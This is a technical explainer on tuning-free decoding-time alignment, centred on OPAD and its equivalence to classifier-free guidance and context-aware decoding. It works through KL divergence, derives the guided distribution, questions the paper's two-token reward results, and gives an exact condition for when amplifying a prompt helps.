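# Tuning-free decoding-time alignment: steering a language model toward written principles by comparing its prompted and unprompted predictions

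## Background: language models, written principles and KL divergence

Tuning-free decoding-time alignment is a group of techniques that make a language model's output follow a written instruction more closely without changing the model. The instruction, or principle, might be "be concise" or a list of safety rules. For every word or word fragment of the answer, a program runs the same model twice, once with the principle in the prompt (the model's input text) and once without it. It then compares the two sets of predictions and amplifies the difference, so that words or fragments the principle made more likely become even more likely. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known version, OPAD, in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* and justified it with an argument about KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

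### From logits to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

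Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and a user asks how long to boil an egg. The model gives a logit of 1.0 to "Seven", 1.4 to "It" (as in "It depends") and 1.9 to "Great" (as in "Great question!"). The exponentials of these logits are 2.72, 4.06 and 6.69, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50.

Choosing a token from those probabilities is a separate step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "Great". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Seven" comes up one time in five on average. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new logits for the longer text. This repeats until the chosen token is one that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

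Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Contrastive Decoding* that always choosing the most probable text tends to produce short, repetitive writing, while sampled text wanders off topic as unlucky draws accumulate. Engineers therefore adjust the next-token distribution before drawing from it. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, list fourteen token-level methods, most of which make this kind of adjustment. Temperature sampling divides every logit by a constant; a temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "Great" from 0.50 to about 0.65. Top-k sampling discards all but the *k* most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability. Principle-guided decoding also adjusts the distribution before each draw, but it computes the correction from a second run of the model.

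A prompt is just a sequence of earlier tokens. Adding "Be concise" before the question about the egg shifts the later logits. The prompted distribution, π_c, gives the model's next-token probabilities when the principle *c* is included with the question and the partial answer. The unprompted distribution, π_0, gives the same model's probabilities for the same question and partial answer without the principle.

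### Alignment by training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and the resulting model continues documents. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and executive orders, and with scraps of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further after pretraining, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

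The classic method for that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to change the language model's weights so that its responses score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty that grows as the model's predictions move away from those it made before this step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

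All this takes a lot of computing. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe can take 10 to 100 times the computing of the final few runs. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open reasoning model, the DPO stage took about 18 hours for one sweep over learning rates, with 64 GPUs on each job, and the developers later extended the best reinforcement-learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, some 113,000 GPU-hours. Those figures are for a general-purpose model, though, and teaching a small model to be brief takes far less. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, concede that adapters, small trainable add-ons to a frozen model, have considerably reduced the computing needed. Adapters still require data and access to the weights. The need for data looks like a stronger argument against training than the computing does, since every new principle calls for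 its own examples and its own training run, and Zhu and colleagues argue that preferences differ too much between people and topics for a single round of training to serve them all.

Whether a model can be aligned without training depends on what it can already produce. Zhu and colleagues rely on the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment mostly settles format and style. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a pretrained model to produce long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to call a change of style. This disagreement matters less for principles about tone, length or persona, because OPAD's developers make a narrower assumption, that the model already has the knowledge to answer but only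 partly follows a principle in its prompt. They say that training is necessary where the knowledge is missing.

### What a principle in the prompt can do

Most people who want a different tone from a chatbot ask for it. Principle prompting means putting the principle in the prompt and decoding as usual. It takes almost no extra effort or computation and works on closed models, so a guidance method has to outperform it to be worth using.

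Models sometimes fail to follow such instructions. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, told GPT4All, a small open assistant, to respond enthusiastically and then asked about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. With ordinary sampling, it gave a sober, encyclopedia-style summary. Zhu and colleagues show a similar case in which a model told to be a charismatic poet gave a plain, direct answer. Both examples come from papers proposing a fix, so they show that the failure happens but give little evidence of how often.

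*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) provides more systematic evidence. Five models wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 simultaneous rules, and a program checked every rule. Five rules were always present, including an exact first word, an exact closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or prohibited particular words. Across 4,800 essays, the share that satisfied every rule fell as the number of rules grew, and by 80 rules it had reached zero for all five models in all four formats used to present the rules.

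Under such strict scoring, a model that followed each rule 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would follow all 80 in fewer than two essays out of a hundred. A model could therefore follow each rule fairly reliably and still have a perfect-response rate of zero. The result is a warning about long lists of safety rules, but it is much less relevant to a single short principle such as "be concise". For such a principle, the limitation of prompting is that it offers no direct control over strength. If the answer is still too long, a user can reword or repeat the request but has no numerical setting to increase.

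### KL divergence

To strengthen a principle's effect, we need a way to express how much the principle has changed the model's predictions. In the egg example, adding "be concise" might change the three probabilities as follows.

| Next token | With the principle (π_c) | Without it (π_0) | Log ratio, log π_c − log π_0 | π_c × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 0.60 | 0.20 | +1.10 | +0.659 |
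| It | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Great | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.61 | −0.161 |

The log ratio records the effect on one token: positive where the principle raises its probability, negative where it lowers it. (The logarithms are natural ones.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence condenses the whole table into one number. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

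where the sum runs over all tokens *x*. In words, it is the average log ratio of tokens drawn from P. Adding up the last column gives KL(π_c ‖ π_0) ≈ 0.498. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Swapping the two distributions changes the result. KL(π_0 ‖ π_c) weights each log ratio by π_0, so the large drop in the probability of "Great" is weighted by 0.50 instead of 0.10, and the total is about 0.585. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the everyday sense, because its value from P to Q can differ from its value from Q to P.

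The asymmetry becomes extreme when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other model uses. If the unprompted probabilities are changed to 0 for "Seven", 0.40 for "It" and 0.60 for "Great", KL(π_c ‖ π_0) contains the term 0.60 × log(0.60 / 0), which is infinite because the unprompted model never produces a token that the prompted model produces 60% of the time. In KL(π_0 ‖ π_c), "Seven" has weight zero and drops out, and the total is 1.19. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but top-k and nucleus sampling do, and even without a zero, a very small denominator can make the divergence very large.

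A statement about KL divergence means little unless the reader knows which distribution comes first. RLHF usually penalizes the divergence of the trained model from the model it started as, in order to keep that divergence small. OPAD's justification involves two divergences. One should be small, but it can't be computed because it depends on the responses people would really want. The other, KL(π_c ‖ π_0), can be computed, and the proposal is to make it large.

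### Methods that act while the model writes

Prompting is the simplest of several ways to influence a model after training. Best-of-N sampling generates N complete answers and keeps the one that a scorer, typically a reward model, rates highest. Reward-guided decoding uses the scorer during generation. In one version that Welleck and colleagues describe, a trained reward model scores the text with each of the *k* most probable next tokens added, and the program raises or lowers the logits according to the scores before sampling a token. Contrast methods use a second prediction instead of a scorer. Of the three methods that go beyond prompting, only contrasting one frozen model's predictions under different prompts requires no preference data, training or reward model.

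The technique has to run the model twice per token, and it needs the probabilities behind each prediction, which commercial services increasingly withhold, according to Welleck and colleagues. In practice, the need for probabilities limits the technique to models with public weights, or to companies applying it to their own models. The literature does not always classify the technique the same way. Pan and colleagues group OPAD with methods that use trained reward models but put its close relatives under "logits difference", perhaps because Zhu and colleagues call their log ratio a reward.

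The idea of comparing two prompts goes back at least to Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), who in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* used it in reverse, to steer a model away from unwanted behaviour. They ran a frozen model once on the ordinary text and once with a preface that invited the behaviour, for example by announcing that the text to come contained rude or disrespectful language. Their algorithm then scaled down the probability of any word that the preface had made more likely, and left the rest alone. Li and colleagues then compared two models of different sizes. Their contrastive decoding subtracts the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert", because they reasoned that repetition and incoherence are worse in the small one. They found the raw difference unreliable on its own. In one example, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of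 only three in a billion under the expert, yet it had the highest log ratio because its probability under the amateur was even lower. (Such a token hardly counts in a KL divergence, which multiplies the log ratio by the token's own tiny probability.) They therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. They also noted a special case, already used in dialogue systems, in which the same model serves as both expert and amateur but sees a shortened context as the amateur, which is very nearly a comparison of prompted and unprompted predictions.

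Tuning-free decoding-time alignment also draws on work in image generation. Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps, at first needed a separate image classifier to push the picture towards a requested label. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier by training the generator to work both with and without the label and combining its two estimates. A classifier can get the label right while ignoring most of the image, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, whereas a generator conditioned on the label has to account for all of it. Stronger guidance brings the images closer to the request and makes them less varied. Sanchez and colleagues applied classifier-free guidance to text and found this easier than might be expected. An image model needs special training to work without the label, but a language model already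 handles text with any beginning, so deleting the prompt is enough.

Sanchez and colleagues ran many of their tests on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, which are pretrained models with no assistant training. That is unusual in the work on written principles, where "base model" often means only the model before guidance. Zhu and colleagues, for example, use the term for Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two small models from 2023 that they describe as instruction-tuned. In most of these experiments, the unprompted distribution therefore comes from an assistant that training has already made fairly helpful and polite. A principle asking for helpfulness has less to change in such a model than one asking for a charismatic poet. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the unprompted model may not be far from the target for general preferences.

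## The decoding rule and how it is computed

OPAD changes the model's probabilities just before the program picks each token. Suppose a user asks what the moon is, and the principle is to answer like a charming poet. For simplicity, assume only three words could open the answer. Without the principle, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.7, "Ah" 0.2 and "It" 0.1. With the principle in the prompt, the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The principle doubles the probability of "Ah", but "The" is still the most probable word, so greedy decoding would open with it either way. OPAD amplifies this shift in the probabilities so that it changes which words the program picks.

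### Two runs and a reward

To choose one token, the program runs the model with and without the principle to get π_c and π_0. For every token *y* in the vocabulary it then computes the log ratio,

r(y) = log π_c(y) − log π_0(y),

and uses these values to adjust π_c. It picks a token from the adjusted distribution, adds that token to both inputs and starts again. The second run roughly doubles the time per token.

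Both inputs receive the same token at each step, so the unprompted run continues the same text as the prompted run instead of writing its own answer. At the tenth token, for example, π_0 is the model's prediction given nine tokens that the principle has already shaped, but without the principle itself. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026), which uses a similar method to keep models faithful to documents, describes the same arrangement with three prompts.

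Zhu and colleagues call the log ratio a reward. In the example, the reward is −0.34 for "The", +0.69 for "Ah" and zero for "It". Unlike the reward in RLHF, this one needs no data on people's choices, and people supply only the text of the principle. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) reuse this reward to balance several principles at once. They note in the appendix that the formula defines a stand-in for people's preferences and does not recover them, so its value depends on how the model responds to the principle. For example, if a model takes "poet" to mean limericks, the reward will favour limericks.

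### The objective and its solution

A program could simply pick the token with the highest reward, but that would ignore how probable the token is. OPAD looks instead for the distribution *p* that maximises

Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · KL(p ‖ π_c).

The sum is the expected reward, the average reward of tokens drawn from *p*. The other term is a penalty that grows as *p* moves away from the prompted distribution, and the positive number β controls how strong it is. RLHF usually maximises an objective of the same form, but it has to train the model's weights to get near the maximum. For a single token with known rewards, the maximum has an exact formula.

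Zhu and colleagues derive it with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for maximising something under a constraint. Here the constraint is that the probabilities add up to one. The method adds λ · (1 − Σ p(y)) to the objective, where λ is an unknown number, and sets the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

r(y) − β · (1 + log( p(y) / π_c(y) )) − λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives

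log( p(y) / π_c(y) ) = r(y)/β − 1 − λ/β.

Only r(y)/β differs from token to token. After exponentiation, the other two terms become a constant factor, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one fixes its value:

p(y) = π_c(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_c(y′) · exp( r(y′)/β ).

The expected reward is linear in *p* and the penalty is strictly convex, so there is one maximum and this is it. Putting the log ratio in place of r(y) turns the exponential into a power of π_c/π_0, which leaves

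p(y) ∝ π_c(y)^(1 + 1/β) · π_0(y)^(−1/β),

where ∝ means "equal after dividing by the total". This is the guided distribution.

Because the penalty keeps *p* close to π_c, every value of β moves the output further toward the principle than prompting alone does. If the penalty kept *p* close to π_0 instead, the same derivation would give π_0 · (π_c/π_0)^(1/β). At β = 1 this equals π_c, which is ordinary prompting, and any larger β would follow the principle less closely than ordinary prompting does.

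The appendix derives the formula for whole responses and then applies it to one token at a time. For a single token, Z is a sum over the vocabulary, which is quick to compute. For a whole response, Z would be a sum over every response the model could write. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes a similar difference for models that write by refining a noisy draft, where guidance is easy to normalise for one token but needs additional methods for a sequence. Moving from responses to tokens therefore changes the procedure, and the Lagrange derivation does not justify that change. The derivation does establish the best distribution for the next token, given the reward and the penalty.

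### The poet example with numbers

At β = 1 the rule multiplies each prompted probability by π_c/π_0. "The" gets 0.5 × 0.5/0.7 = 0.357, "Ah" gets 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and "It" stays at 0.1. Dividing each value by their sum, 1.257, gives the fourth row below.

| | The | Ah | It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted (π_0) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Prompted (π_c) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Guided, β = 2 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
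| Guided, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Guided, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

A smaller β weakens the penalty and so strengthens the guidance. Adding the principle to the prompt didn't change the model's probability for "It", so its reward is zero. "It" still loses half its probability by the bottom row because "Ah" takes a growing share of the total.

At β = 1, the guided distribution scores higher on the objective than either the prompted distribution or one that puts all the probability on "Ah". The prompted distribution has an expected reward of 0.109, which is exactly KL(π_c ‖ π_0), and no penalty, so its total is 0.109. Putting all the probability on "Ah" raises the expected reward to 0.693 but brings a penalty of 0.916, for a total of −0.223. The guided distribution has an expected reward of 0.346 and a penalty of 0.117, for a total of 0.229.

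This differs from lowering the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares the prompted probabilities before normalising, which would raise "The" from 0.50 to about 0.60. The guided distribution at β = 1 also squares them, but then divides by π_0, which lowers the probability of "The".

With greedy decoding, changing β affects the output only when it changes which token scores highest. "Ah" overtakes "The" as the opening word once β falls below about 4.6, so β = 2, β = 1 and β = 0.5 all produce the same opening word. Lowering β further can change the answer only by changing the top token at another position. Zhu and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout their main experiments, with β = 1 for general helpfulness and summarising and β = 2 for personas and styles.

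Strong guidance can favour very improbable tokens. If the example also included a stray fragment with a probability of one in ten thousand under the prompt and one in ten million without it, the ratio would be 1,000. The fragment would get 0.3 per cent of the guided distribution at β = 2 and 7 per cent at β = 1, but 98 per cent at β = 0.5, where the rule squares the ratio. OPAD is safer than the raw log ratio that Li and colleagues found unreliable, because π_c remains a factor in the formula. However, this protection weakens as β shrinks, and OPAD's algorithm has no cut-off for implausible tokens. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), a paper on getting models to obey standing instructions, uses the same formula and adds a cut-off modelled on Li and colleagues'.

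### An existing formula

Sanchez and colleagues had already published this rule for language models two years earlier, as classifier-free guidance. Their version is

log p(y) = log π_0(y) + γ · ( log π_c(y) − log π_0(y) ),

up to normalisation, where γ is the guidance strength. Collecting the terms gives π_c to the power γ times π_0 to the power 1 − γ, and setting γ = 1 + 1/β turns that into OPAD's guided distribution. The three values of β in the table correspond to γ = 1.5, 2 and 3.

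Written this way, the rule follows a straight line in log-probabilities from the unprompted prediction through the prompted one. Setting γ = 0 gives the unprompted prediction, γ = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and larger values continue in the same direction. Using γ also makes experiments easier to compare. Sanchez and colleagues ran their standard benchmarks at γ = 1.5, the strength OPAD uses for personas, and got an enthusiastic account of the Cambridge Analytica scandal from GPT4All at γ = 5, equivalent to β = 0.25.

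The rule had a third name as well. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, called it context-aware decoding and used it to make models believe the documents in front of them. When LLaMA had a text in its prompt saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, it still answered "Two" to the question of how many the country had won. Their remedy was to sample from

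softmax( (1 + α) · logit_c − α · logit_0 ),

with the logits computed with and without the document. Logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant for each run, and the constant cancels in the softmax, so this is OPAD's rule with α = 1/β. The settings coincide too: Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 where the document contradicted what the model had learned, which correspond to β = 2 and β = 1. In one of their tests the added text is an instruction, to write a quote ending in the word "early", and the model has to continue "Better late than". That is a written principle in all but name.

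Zhu and colleagues cite neither of these papers, but they compare OPAD with an adapted form of self-contrastive decoding, which they give as π_c + α · (π_c − π_0). This method amplifies the same difference as OPAD but uses probabilities instead of their logarithms. In the poet example with α = 1, it gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, close to OPAD's 0.28, 0.64 and 0.08, though at α = 3 the probability of "The" would be negative. So OPAD's rule for the current token was not new. OPAD added the KL-divergence argument for the rule and an extra term in the reward.

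Methods that share this formula can still differ in what the second prompt leaves out, which changes π_0. In their benchmark tests, Sanchez and colleagues started the unprompted run at the last token of the prompt. That run included almost none of the question, so guidance strengthened the whole prompt, including the question. OPAD keeps the question in both prompts and strengthens only the principle. *Two Views, Two Strengths* treats context-aware decoding and Instructive Decoding as special cases of one scoring rule that differ in the prompt they subtract. Instructive Decoding puts an opposite instruction in that prompt. The full rule subtracts two comparison prompts, each with its own strength, so a user can amplify an instruction more than a document.

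### The model as its own classifier

Classifier-free guidance comes with an interpretation that OPAD's derivation lacks. Imagine a classifier that reads an unfinished answer and estimates the probability that someone wrote it under the principle *c*. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a text given a principle to the probability of a principle given a text, says that

π_c(y) / π_0(y) = P(c | answer so far, y) / P(c | answer so far).

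The ratio is therefore the factor by which adding *y* multiplies the classifier's estimate. If the estimate is 20 per cent before the first word, "Ah" doubles it to 40 per cent and "The" lowers it to about 14 per cent. The two runs of the language model supply the ratio, so no separate classifier is needed.

In these terms, the guided distribution is proportional to π_0(y) · P(c | answer so far, y)^γ. At γ = 1 this is Bayes' rule and gives ordinary prompting. At γ = 2 the program counts the classifier's evidence twice. Probability theory does not require this, but the practical reason is that counting the evidence once often leaves "The" as the most probable token.

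This interpretation helps explain one way guidance could go wrong. People want the answer to obey the principle, but the implicit classifier estimates whether the principle was in the prompt. The two usually go together, but a model told to be brief might tend to begin with "In short", which is good evidence that the instruction was in the prompt even when three paragraphs follow. Guidance would amplify the phrase along with any real brevity.

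Bayes' rule holds exactly only if π_0 is an average of the model's predictions over all the principles it might have received, weighted by how likely each one is. An image generator trained for guidance comes close to this because it learns both predictions from the same pictures. A language model gives a usable unprompted prediction without such training, but its two predictions are not guaranteed to satisfy Bayes' rule. For example, the stray fragment's ratio of 1,000 is consistent with the rule only if the classifier's estimate before that token was 0.1 per cent or less, since no probability can exceed one. The decoding formula works even if the predictions don't satisfy the rule, so the classifier is best treated as an aid to intuition.

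### The previous token's log ratio

So far the reward has been the log ratio of the current token. OPAD's published reward also includes the token before it:

r = log ratio of token t − 1 + log ratio of token t.

Zhu and colleagues reason that neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so using two steps should capture more of the divergence between the prompted and unprompted responses while keeping the focus on the current choice.

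As written, the added term doesn't change the probabilities. When the program chooses token *t*, the previous token is already fixed, so its log ratio is the same for every candidate. Suppose it is 0.8. At β = 1 the rule multiplies all three weights in the poet example by exp(0.8), about 2.23, giving 0.795, 1.780 and 0.223. The total grows by the same factor, to 2.798, so after division the probabilities are again 0.28, 0.64 and 0.08. Adding the log ratios of more earlier tokens doesn't change them either, because those cancel in the same way. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026), which used OPAD as a baseline for getting AI agents to refuse malicious requests, defines the reward as the log ratio of the whole answer up to the current token. Everything before that token cancels there too, so this formula and the two-step formula both give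 the same guided distribution as the current token's log ratio alone.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report different results for different sums. They compared OPAD with principle prompting using rewards that covered one to four tokens, and introduced a discount factor of 0.6 because earlier tokens should matter less. The extra terms are still constants after discounting, so they still have no effect. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the judge preferred each method's answer; the rest were ties.

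| Tokens in the reward | Vicuna: win / lose | Mistral: win / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Current only | 30.3 / 22.3 | 30.3 / 22.0 |
| Current and previous | 35.8 / 23.5 | 38.3 / 22.3 |
| Last three | 32.9 / 23.0 | 37.3 / 23.8 |
| Last four | 33.1 / 22.8 | 35.8 / 25.3 |

They suggest the pattern arises because two tokens are enough and longer sums make the adjustment too coarse. But by their equations, all four rows should describe the same method. Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so the answers should be identical across rows apart from rounding errors.

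Noise is one possible explanation. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may give different verdicts on the same pair of answers, and the rows may come from different random samples of 400 questions. Adding the previous token increases OPAD's lead over prompting from 8.0 to 12.3 points on Vicuna and from 8.3 to 16.0 on Mistral. If the samples are separate, each increase has a standard error of about five points, so chance could account for both. The eight-point rise in Mistral's wins alone is harder to attribute to chance because it is more than twice its standard error.

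The other possibility is that the program computes something different from the printed equation. The paper describes the model's predictions as a table with one row per position and one column per vocabulary token. A programmer working from that table could easily add the whole row of log ratios for position t − 1 to the row for position *t*. The added term would then differ between candidates, so it would not cancel. In the poet example, "Ah" would carry its +0.69 from the first position to the second, and at β = 1 its weight there would double, although the principle's effect on "Ah" as an opening word is a poor guide to whether it should come next. Such a rule would tend to favour repeating words whose probability the principle had just raised. The judge might still rate the results well, but neither the Lagrange derivation nor the Bayes interpretation would apply to them.

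We can't tell from the equations which explanation is right, and the answer affects how to read OPAD's other results. The two-token figures in the table also appear in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. If the program adds whole rows, that comparison tests a variant of classifier-free guidance with an extra, unexplained term. The current-token row is the cleanest test of the formula itself, and in that row OPAD leads prompting with the principle alone by about eight points on both models.

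## Theory: when maximising the KL divergence brings the model closer to the target

OPAD's rule pushes the output further in whatever direction the principle has already moved it. In the poet example, the principle raised the probability of "Ah" from 0.2 to 0.4, and guidance at β = 1 raises it to 0.64. That is close to ideal if people who wanted a poetic answer would open with "Ah" 60% of the time, but if they would do so 40% of the time, the prompted model was already right and guidance made it worse. Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for expecting an improvement. The argument has a gap, which an exact condition can fill for a single token.

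### Proposition 1 and its proof

Write T for the target distribution, meaning the responses that people following the principle would want. In their Proposition 1, Zhu and colleagues claim that maximising KL(π_c ‖ π_0), which a program can compute, is a surrogate for minimising KL(T ‖ π_c), which it cannot, under three conditions:

- The unprompted distribution is a poor approximation of the target.
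- The principle matches the target well.
- The unprompted distribution has broader support than the prompted one. (The support is the set of tokens with a probability above zero.)

Zhu and colleagues give a one-paragraph proof in an appendix. They reason that the unprompted distribution lies far from the target because it fits poorly, and that following the principle brings the prompted distribution closer because the principle matches the target. The unprompted support contains the prompted one, so maximising the divergence lets the prompted distribution concentrate on the regions that matter to the target and filter out the rest. They conclude that the surrogate works.

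This argument makes the claim plausible but does not derive it, because no step connects the size of KL(π_c ‖ π_0) to the size of KL(T ‖ π_c). Moving π_c away from π_0 in the direction of T brings it closer to T at first, but it can overshoot, and moving it further then takes it away from T. Knowing that T is far from π_0, and in which direction, is therefore not enough to tell whether increasing KL(π_c ‖ π_0) further would help.

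The egg example shows the gap. Without the principle "be concise", the model gives "Seven", "It" and "Great" probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5; with it, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the target is also 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The unprompted distribution is a poor fit, with a divergence of about 0.50 from the target, the principle matches the target perfectly, and all three tokens have positive probability. The conditions therefore hold, at least if "broader" includes "equally broad", and the proof needs only this weaker reading. But the prompted model already matches the target, so any change to its probabilities moves it away from the target. Guidance at β = 1 raises the probability of "Seven" to 0.85 and increases the divergence from the target from zero to 0.25.

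Zhu and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that the prompted model falls short of the principle, but they leave this assumption out of the proposition and the proof.

### What the literal maximum would be

The proposition has a second problem. For a given model and principle, π_c is fixed, so there is nothing to maximise unless something else varies. Zhu and colleagues write the maximum over the constrained policy itself, which, read literally, means searching all distributions *q* for the one with the largest KL(q ‖ π_0).

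KL divergence is convex in *q*, so the divergence of a mixture of two distributions is never larger than the same weighted average of their divergences. The divergence therefore reaches its maximum when *q* puts all its probability on one token *y*. Its value is then −log π_0(y), which is largest for the token to which the unprompted model gives the lowest probability. In the poet example, it is 0.36 for "The", 1.61 for "Ah" and 2.30 for "It".

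The literal optimum therefore always opens with "It", the one word whose probability the principle left unchanged. This would happen whatever the principle was, because KL(q ‖ π_0) does not depend on it. With a full vocabulary, the optimum would usually be gibberish. For example, Li and colleagues found that the nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of 8 in 100 trillion under their smaller model, so putting all the probability on that token would give a divergence of about 30.

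OPAD doesn't do this, because the objective it actually maximises contains a penalty for leaving the prompted distribution. The expected log ratio under *q* is KL(q ‖ π_0) − KL(q ‖ π_c), so the whole objective from the previous section can be rewritten as

KL(q ‖ π_0) − (1 + β) · KL(q ‖ π_c).

Moving away from the unprompted distribution raises the objective, but moving away from the prompted one lowers it more. At β = 1, putting all the probability on "It" adds 2.30 and subtracts 4.61, while the guided distribution adds 0.46 and subtracts 0.23. If β were zero, only the expected log ratio would remain, and the best choice would always be "Ah". That choice reflects the principle, but every poem would begin the same way.

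Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, prove a more general result. They combine several distributions by minimising a weighted sum of the output's KL divergences from each of them. Individual weights can be negative, but their sum must be positive. If the sum is negative, the problem becomes maximising a KL divergence, which they say "gives no meaningful notion in practice". In OPAD, the weights are 1 + β for the prompted distribution and −1 for the unprompted one, so they add up to β and meet the theorem's condition when β is positive.

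One of their examples matches OPAD's rule at β = 1. They doubled the log-probabilities of a Llama 2 chat model prompted to be formal, subtracted those of the same model without that prompt, and asked for something interesting about pandas. The formal prompt alone produced a polite opening about "fascinating creatures". The combination gave the species' Latin name and addressed the reader as "user", which is more formal but not obviously what a reader would want.

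The same danger exists in RLHF. Korbak and Perez (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising reward alone inevitably collapses a language model into a degenerate distribution. They show that with a KL penalty, the procedure approximates a Bayesian update, in which the original model is the starting belief and the reward is the evidence. In OPAD, the prompted model serves as the starting belief. Much of the method's safety comes from that choice, which does not appear in Proposition 1.

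### An exact condition for one token

For a single token, a few lines of algebra settle when guidance helps. Using the guidance strength γ = 1 + 1/β, the guided distribution is

p_γ(y) = π_0(y) · exp( γ · r(y) ) / Z(γ), where Z(γ) = Σ π_0(y) · exp( γ · r(y) )

and r(y) is the log ratio. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives the distance that matters, from the target to the guided distribution:

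KL(T ‖ p_γ) = KL(T ‖ π_0) − γ · E_T[r] + log Z(γ).

Here E_T[r] is the mean log ratio over tokens drawn from the target. It is high if people would often choose words that the principle makes more likely.

The next step is to see how this divergence changes as γ grows. The first term does not depend on γ, and the second contributes a slope of −E_T[r]. For the third, Brekelmans, Nielsen and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, supply the fact needed. They study the family of distributions obtained by mixing two distributions in log-probabilities, and the slope of log Z(γ) in such a family is the mean log ratio under p_γ itself. So

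slope of KL(T ‖ p_γ) = E_{p_γ}[r] − E_T[r].

Guidance improves the fit as long as the guided distribution has a lower mean log ratio than the target.

At γ = 1 the guided distribution is just the prompted one, and its mean log ratio is KL(π_c ‖ π_0) by definition. The target's mean log ratio is KL(T ‖ π_0) − KL(T ‖ π_c), as adding and subtracting log T shows. Turning the strength up from plain prompting therefore helps at first if and only if

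KL(T ‖ π_0) > KL(T ‖ π_c) + KL(π_c ‖ π_0).

The divergence from the target to the unprompted model must exceed the sum of the divergences from the target to the prompted model and from the prompted model to the unprompted one. An ordinary distance can't satisfy this condition because it obeys the triangle inequality, but KL divergence can when the prompt has moved the model's predictions in a useful direction but not far enough.

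Suppose the target in the poet example is 0.3 for "The", 0.6 for "Ah" and 0.1 for "It". The left side is then 0.405 and the right side is 0.090 + 0.109 = 0.199, so guidance helps. In the egg example, the prompted distribution equals the target, so the two sides are equal and the slope at γ = 1 is zero. Plain prompting is then the best point on the path, and every larger γ moves the model further from the target.

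The exact condition also changes what the assumptions in Proposition 1 should be. A badly fitting unprompted model is neither sufficient, as the egg example showed, nor necessary. For example, the principle might move the probabilities of "The" and "Ah" only from 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.68 and 0.22, while the target is 0.66 and 0.24 and "It" stays at 0.10 throughout. The unprompted distribution is then an excellent approximation by most standards, with a divergence from the target of just 0.005. Guidance at β = 1 still removes nearly all the remaining error, because the prompted model has moved about halfway to the target.

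This is relevant to Zhu and colleagues' tests of general helpfulness. They concede that an instruction-tuned model may not be a poor approximation there, and suggest that a carefully worded principle can make up for it. Under the exact condition, this weakens their case less than it seems to. They need evidence that the prompted model falls short of the principle, however small the distances are.

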